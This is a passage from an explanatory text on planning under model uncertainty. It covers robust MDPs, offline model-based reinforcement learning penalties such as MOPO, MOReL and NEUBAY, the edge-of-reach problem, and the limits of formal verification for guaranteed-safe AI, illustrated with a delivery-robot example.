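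Suppose the delivery robot is moving at 1 metre per second. It travels 33 cm in that time, then needs another 25 cm to stop if it brakes at 2 m/s². On a slippery floor where it can brake at only 0.5 m/s², it needs a full metre to stop, so the condition that caused the warning also makes it harder to respond. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* states the general requirement that a system must detect a hazard and respond to it before the hazard becomes unrecoverable.

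The size of the model's errors in one place may also not show how wrong it is in another. The robot's predictions can be perfect along a corridor, which shrinks the radius and leaves the filter least cautious just as the robot turns onto a ramp that the model has wrong. Cao and Bansal partly allow for this by starting every run with the widest radius, before any errors are on record, but the radius still shrinks after a long accurate stretch. If a mistake does its damage in one step, such as deleting the wrong folder, the planner observes the error too late to prevent the harm.

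### What a warning is worth

A warning helps only if it leads to a better action. In Younger's navigation experiments, when planners had no safer alternative, they carried out plans that the model had marked as unsafe. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, an uncertain robot could look again from another angle, touch the object, slow down, ask a person or decline the task.

Stopping isn't always safe. A two-legged robot that freezes may fall over, and one carrying a person or a hot pan has to put its load down first. The robot also needs enough battery power and braking ability left to carry out the safe alternative, so its designers have to reserve both before the task begins. If the alternative is to hand control to a human operator, the operator needs the information, time and authority to take over.

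The value of a warning also depends on how often it is false and how good the alternative is. Suppose a trip by ramp takes 10 minutes if the model is right about the ramp and 60 if it is badly wrong, as it is for 10% of ramps. A robot that always takes the ramp averages 15 minutes. Suppose a warning then goes off for 80% of the ramps the model is wrong about, but also for 20% of the ramps it is right about. If the robot takes a 20-minute corridor whenever it gets a warning, its average falls to 13.6 minutes.

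Most of these warnings are false, because good ramps are much more common than bad ones. After a warning, the ramp would still take only 25.4 minutes on average, so an alternative that takes longer than that isn't worth taking. If the corridor took 30 minutes, a robot that took it after every warning would average 16.2 minutes, which is worse than if it ignored them all.

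## Does cautious planning solve the problem?

Because warnings can come too late, some planners build caution into the plan itself. They consider every model that fits the evidence and choose the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. This approach prevents many confident mistakes, but it also rules out some good plans, and its guarantees hold only if the true model is among those considered.

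### Planning for the worst plausible model

In a robust Markov decision process, the planner knows only that the transition probabilities P belong to an uncertainty set 𝒫. It looks for the policy that achieves

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of J_P(π),

where J_P(π) is again the value of policy π under P. Two works from the early 2000s showed how to solve such problems: Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, which became a journal article in 2005, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Iyengar describes the problem as a game in which the planner chooses a policy and an adversary, having seen it, picks the transition probabilities that hurt it most.

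Suppose the delivery robot's designers know only that the slip rate on the ramp is between 0 and 30%. At 30%, the ramp takes 25 minutes on average, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the 20-minute corridor. This saves an average of 5 minutes a trip if the true rate is 30%, but adds 9 minutes if it is 2%. If these were the only two possible rates, the corridor would be better on average only if the 30% rate had a probability above 64%.

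The choice also depends on how the designers define "worst". Regret is the time lost compared with the best choice in hindsight. The ramp's regret is at most 5 minutes, but the corridor's can reach 10, because a ramp that is never slippery takes only 10 minutes. A planner that minimises the largest regret would therefore choose the ramp. It could do better by choosing at random, with a two-thirds chance of taking the ramp, which limits the expected regret to 3.3 minutes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) notes that the two criteria can favour different policies, and that randomising can reduce regret.

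Worst-case planning protects against the optimizer's curse. If the set of probabilities the planner considers includes the true ones, every policy's real value is at least its worst-case value. This holds for all policies at once, so it holds for the one the planner picks, however many it compares. For sets built from data, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) states that the chosen policy is at least as likely to achieve its worst-case value as the set is to contain the true probabilities. The guarantee is for the average result, so a single trip can still go badly.

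### What makes the worst case computable

For an arbitrary uncertainty set, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case in a reasonable time. Iyengar and others avoid this by assuming rectangularity: the adversary's choice of probabilities in one state doesn't restrict its choices in any other. It can then minimise separately in each state, and the Bellman equation becomes

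V(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′) ],

where 𝒫(s, a) is the set of plausible probabilities for the next state. In an earlier conference paper, Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed that with well-chosen sets this takes hardly more computation than ordinary planning.

Rectangularity can make the planner far too cautious. Suppose the robot has to pass ten ramps in turn and can bypass each one through a 20-minute corridor. The designers know that at most one ramp has lost its coating, so at least nine have a slip rate of 2% and the other may have 30%. Taking all the ramps then averages at most 9 × 11 + 25 = 124 minutes, compared with 200 for the corridors. But a rectangular set can't express "at most one", so it also includes the case where all ten ramps are worn and the average is 250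 minutes. The robot plans for that case and takes the corridors, which are at least 76 minutes slower on average than the ramps.

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes the same point geometrically. If the plausible models form a ball, a rectangular set is like a box, and the adversary picks the corners, where many unlikely errors occur together. The sets that make the best use of limited data often aren't rectangular, according to *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023). But *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) proved that only rectangular sets work with dynamic programming in general. Some other sets work if rewards don't depend on the next state, but each of those gives the same answers as some rectangular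 set. Designers who want a less cautious plan therefore need other algorithms, which may be slow or only approximate.

Nilim and El Ghaoui also let the adversary choose new probabilities at every step, because the game with fixed probabilities seems hard to solve. Against such an adversary, a planner can't learn anything from experience. An example from Grand-Clément shows how many points this can lose. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a state worth 1 point and the other to a state worth nothing, and the agent then returns to the start. The same action always leads to the point, but the agent doesn't know which one it is. With γ = 0.99, the best policy that ignores the past chooses at random each time and collects about 24.9 points. A policy that chooses at random once and remembers the result collects about 49.3.

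### How large should the doubt be?

The designers also have to choose the size of the uncertainty set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, an earlier paper with the same title as Grand-Clément's notes, builds the set from past observations so that it contains the true parameters with a chosen probability. If the robot has crossed the ramp n times without slipping, a 95% upper limit on the slip rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The limit is 45% after 5 crossings, 19% after 14 and 6% after 50. A worst-case planner would start using the ramp after 14 crossings without a slip, when the limit drops below the 20% threshold. Until then it avoids the ramp, so someone else has to arrange those crossings.

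Such a region reflects only sampling error, so 14 crossings on dry days say nothing about wet ones.

The shape of the set of plausible distributions also matters. Nilim and El Ghaoui advise against giving each transition probability its own interval, because intervals represent statistical uncertainty poorly and can lead to very cautious policies. They prefer to limit the relative entropy between the plausible distributions and the estimated one.

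The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a softer version of this approach. Instead of banning models outside a set, they charge the adversary for moving away from the estimate P̂. The planner values an action by

min over Q of { E_Q[V] + θ D(Q ‖ P̂) },

where Q is the adversary's distribution of outcomes, V is the value of each outcome, D is relative entropy and θ is the price of moving away. A high price leaves the adversary close to the estimate, while a low one lets it assume almost anything. For a single decision, the minimum has a simple form:

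−θ log E_P̂[exp(−V/θ)].

Suppose the robot's model puts the slip rate at 2%, and V is the travel time with a minus sign. The planner then treats the ramp as follows:

| Price θ, in minutes | Adversary's slip rate | Time charged to the ramp | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 11.7 min | ramp |
| 20 | 20% | 14.0 min | ramp |
| 12 | 57% | 19.8 min | ramp |
| 10 | 75% | 23.7 min | corridor |

The formula gives a time lower than the average at the adversary's slip rate, because it subtracts the adversary's penalty from that average.

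To choose θ, Hansen and Sargent ask how easily a statistical test could distinguish the adversary's model from the original with the available data. At θ = 20, the two models' slip rates are 20% and 2%. After 5 crossings, the best test would pick the wrong model about 21% of the time, so it is still reasonable to worry about the adversary's rate. After 50 crossings, the test would be wrong only about 1% of the time, and the designers could raise θ.

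However, this adversary can't add an outcome to which the model gives zero probability. If the model estimates a slip rate of exactly zero after five smooth crossings, any other rate has infinite relative entropy, so the planner treats the ramp as certain to take 10 minutes, whatever the penalty on the adversary's changes. Swapping the two distributions in the relative entropy, as Nilim and El Ghaoui do in one of their versions, avoids this problem. For the same reason, the upper limits above allow for slips even when nobody has observed one.

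### Penalties for uncertain plans

Searching through all plausible alternatives is rarely practical for a learned model with millions of parameters. Two methods from 2020 replace the search with a simple change to the rewards. Both are for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy must learn from a fixed record with no new trials.

MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, trains a policy inside the model on the reward

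r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, instead treats a state and action as an unknown pair if the models in an ensemble disagree about them by more than a set amount. Trying an unknown pair in the model ends the rollout with a large penalty.

MOPO's guarantee follows from the same kind of argument as the simulation lemma. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that u is never smaller than the model's true error, measured by total variation distance. Let E(π) be the total discounted u that policy π collects inside the model, and set λ = γ/(1 − γ). The policy's predicted value then differs from its real value by at most λE(π). The penalised value, J̃(π) = J_P̂(π) − λE(π), is therefore never above the real value and never more than 2λE(π) below it.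 If π̂ is the policy with the highest penalised value, then for every other policy π,

J_P(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π) ≥ J_P(π) − 2λE(π).

In other words, π̂ does almost as well as any policy that stays where the model is accurate. MOReL has a similar guarantee, in which how far its policy can fall short of the best policy depends on the model's error in the known region and on how soon the best policy would leave that region.

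Without pessimism, a guarantee generally requires data that cover every policy the planner might choose. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with a tree of choices in which each path is a different policy. Twenty left-or-right choices produce more than a million paths, too many for any dataset of reasonable size to cover. A pessimistic planner needs good data on only one good path, because it lowers its estimates of paths the data cover poorly.

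This would have helped with the 100 little-used routes described earlier. A planner that trusts its estimates almost always picks one of them over the faster corridor. If the planner adds two standard deviations, or 8 minutes, to each estimate, it makes this mistake only about 6% of the time. But if one of the routes really took 15 minutes, the planner would usually reject it too.

The guarantee depends on u being large enough everywhere, but ensemble disagreement is too small when the models share an error. More generally, according to Steier's *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), existing guarantees for learning from fixed data assume that the model class contains the truth, and the case where it doesn't is still poorly understood.

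The theory also requires a very large penalty. With γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so an error of 0.01 per step subtracts 0.99 from a possible reward of 1. Researchers instead adjust the penalty until the policy works well. On the standard benchmarks, they usually do this by testing policies in the true environment. A hospital or a robot operator working from fixed records may not be able to run such tests.

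### When a perfect model made planners fail

If penalties work because they protect against model errors, a better model should need less protection and give better results. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and leaving everything else unchanged. A perfect model has no error, so the penalty falls to zero and all penalty methods become the same. In the table, "medium" data come from a moderately good policy, and a score of 100 means expert performance. The penalty method is MOBILE, a leading one at the time, and RAVL is the researchers' own alternative:

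| Simulated robot and data | Penalty method, learned model | Penalty method, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
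| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

With the true dynamics, the penalty method's score collapsed on five of the nine datasets and fell by between a fifth and a third on two more. Because the true dynamics contain no model errors, such errors can't explain these drops.

The cause was the short rollouts, which these methods use to keep prediction errors from growing. Each rollout starts from a recorded state and lasts only k steps. The learning algorithm then updates its estimate of each action's value, Q, by

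Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, π(s′)),

so the estimate for one state relies on the estimate for the next. Some states are so far from the recorded ones that a rollout can reach them only on its last step. The algorithm uses their values to update earlier states but never tries an action from them, so it never corrects those values. Sims and colleagues call them edge-of-reach states.

Suppose the estimate for one such state is 50 points too high. The state before it then looks up to 49.5 points better than it is, and the one before that up to 49, so the policy learns to head for the edge. Because one network supplies all the estimates, raising the estimates near the edge can also raise the estimate at the edge, and the error can keep growing.

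Sims and colleagues confirmed the cause in a simple two-dimensional world. With 10-step rollouts, learning failed even though the model was exact. The failure disappeared when they supplied the correct values at edge-of-reach states, which made up only 0.4% of the states in training. On the robot tasks with a learned model and no penalty, the estimated values also exploded, but the predicted rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones. Rewards would have had to be around 100 million to explain those values.

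Penalties on model error had therefore accidentally solved a different problem, that of edge-of-reach states. Ensembles tend to disagree more about states far from the data, which is also where edge-of-reach states tend to be. RAVL addresses these states directly by training several value estimates and using the lowest. This is also pessimistic, but about the value of a state instead of the transition that leads to it.

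Penalties on model error could still be useful despite this result. Sims and colleagues note that learned models are very accurate on these benchmarks, so errors in the dynamics could matter more elsewhere. Someone with a perfect model could also use longer rollouts. But a high benchmark score for a penalty method is weak evidence that its uncertainty estimates detect model errors.

### Averaging instead of assuming the worst

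A planner can take uncertainty seriously without assuming the worst. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, introduced NEUBAY, which looks for the policy with the best average result over the plausible models:

max over π of E[ J_m(π) ], with each model m weighted by its probability given the data.

The policy has a memory, so it can work out during use which of the models it is facing. Chua and colleagues' planner also averaged over an ensemble, but it didn't train a policy to learn from its own experience in this way.

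Ni and colleagues illustrate the difference with a choice between two slot machines. The player gets 100 plays in total. All the recorded data come from machine A, which pays 1 point half the time. Nothing is known about B, so the ensemble's estimates for it disagree about ten times as much as those for A. A planner with a large enough penalty always uses A, even if B pays every time. NEUBAY's policy tries B for a while and then keeps using whichever machine seems better. It scores slightly lower than the cautious planner when B is worse than A, and much higher when B is better.

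In a simple version of this strategy, the player tries B ten times and stays with it only if it pays at least six times. If every payout rate for B is equally likely, this player collects about 60 points on average, compared with 50 for a player who always uses A. At worst, B never pays and the trial loses an average of 5 points compared with using A.

That trial is low-risk because a bad result loses only a fraction of a point. If each use of B also had a 5% chance of ending the game, ten tries would end it 40% of the time. A planner that averages over models would allow for this only if some of its models included the danger.

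Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets from four groups of simulated control tasks:

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method with a world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, walking and running | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL, walking and running | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit, handling objects | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze, navigation | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY set a new best average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, with a statistically significant lead on 3. But the best pessimistic method had a higher average in every group, by a large margin on AntMaze.

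NEUBAY's results depended on the data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour, and on 5 of 7 with medium-quality behaviour and moderate variety. On medium-quality data with little variety, it was among the best on only 3 of 15. This makes sense, because staying close to the behaviour in the data costs a planner little when that behaviour is competent but leaves it hardly any room to improve when it is poor.

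Ni and colleagues also added a penalty to NEUBAY and kept everything else the same. On the 12 D4RL datasets in the table, a small penalty barely changed the average score, but the largest reduced it from 80.1 to 57.4. The effect varied widely between tasks. On one dataset for the one-legged Hopper robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. On AntMaze, every penalty they tried made NEUBAY worse, so its lack of a penalty probably doesn't explain its poor results there.

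NEUBAY was also tuned. Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, as researchers commonly do for competing methods.

### Short or long rollouts?

NEUBAY's rollouts commonly ran for 64 to 512 steps. This seems to contradict the case for short horizons, since the safe horizon was only 11 steps for a model that is 99% right at each step. But a short rollout doesn't remove the rest of the future from the calculation. The value estimate at its end has to cover everything that follows:

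predicted value = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_{H−1} + γ^H × (estimated value at the end).

With γ = 0.99, the last term has a weight of 0.90 after 10 steps, 0.37 after 100 and 0.05 after 300. A longer rollout relies more on the model and less on the value estimate, so the best length depends on which of them is worse. Suppose the model overstates the reward at step t by 0.005 × t. The total overestimate is then:

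| Rollout length | Value estimate 50 points too high | Value estimate 5 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 45.4 | 4.7 |
| 100 steps | 31.4 | 14.9 |
| 300 steps | 42.2 | 40.0 |

The short rollout is best when the value estimate is good, but 100 steps are better than either 10 or 300 when it is bad. Pessimistic methods can use short rollouts because they keep the value estimate low. NEUBAY does not, so it needs longer ones.

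NEUBAY also varies the length of its rollouts, ending each one when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the recorded data. When Ni and colleagues lowered this threshold to the 90th percentile, rollouts became shorter, value estimates became far too high, and the average score on the D4RL walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5. They also limited how far each predicted step could change the state. In one task, predictions without this limit went badly wrong within about ten steps.

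The cut-off works only if disagreement rises when predictions go wrong. NEUBAY's models predict the robot's state directly, but in the latent models that Berger and colleagues studied, disagreement stayed low while errors grew. With those models, the same rule could let a bad rollout continue for hundreds of steps.

Long rollouts in training are also compatible with short horizons in search. NEUBAY uses long rollouts to train a policy, which then reacts to real observations at every step. A planner that searches for a single sequence of actions can fit the sequence to the model's errors, and a longer sequence gives it more chances to do so.

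### What a proof covers

Penalties and averages give no assurance about a particular system. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a stricter standard with three parts: a world model, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a chance of harm below one in a million. The model can also include its own uncertainty, for example as a set of possible distributions. The proof then covers the worst case, as in robust Markov decision processes.

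Such a proof would rule out a class of planning failures. It covers every situation in the model, including those where a tested policy may fail because nobody tried them. If the proof also covers every policy the planner could choose, the planner can't find an exception by searching harder.

But the proof covers the model, not the world. If the model misplaces at most a share δ of the probability at each step, then over T steps

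P_world(harm) ≤ P_model(harm) + 1 − (1 − δ)^T.

Suppose the proof limits the probability of harm in the model to one in a million over 1,000 steps, and δ is 0.0001. The second term is then 9.5%, so the limit for the real world is almost 100,000 times higher than the proven one. Reducing the second term to one in 100,000 would require δ to be about one in 100 million. Even if every departure from the model were visible, establishing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million steps without a departure. At ten steps a second, that is nearly a year of testing, and the result would apply only to the conditions tested.

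Andrew Dickson's criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) centres on this gap. He argues that proofs apply to symbols, that many of the dangers people worry about involve biology or human behaviour too complex to model well enough, and that the exact starting conditions of a physical system are hard to measure. Proofs are becoming easier to find. Grand-Clément, for instance, credits ChatGPT with finding two of the NP-hardness proofs in the notes. But Dickson's objection would hold even if finding proofs took no effort, because a better prover doesn't make the model's assumptions true.

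Supporters can reply that the model doesn't have to be exact. Upper limits on a robot arm's speed and reach, together with a fence, may be enough to prove that the arm can't hit anyone. Engineers can check these limits directly, and the limits leave a margin for whatever the model omits. A monitor can also check whether the assumptions hold and switch to a simpler controller if they fail, although, like the warnings in the previous section, it may respond too late. The approach is most convincing for narrow systems like this, where people can state and test the important assumptions. It is much harder to apply to an AI system that advises a government or designs new organisms, because nobody can list all the ways its actions could cause harm.

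Widening the uncertainty set makes it more likely to contain the true values, but it also makes the plan more cautious. If the set allows any slip rate from 0 to 100%, it must contain the ramp's true rate, but the robot will take the corridor however good the ramp is. The proof that the trip takes 20 minutes then depends on the corridor staying clear. The designers assumed it would, so the set doesn't include the possibility that it is blocked.
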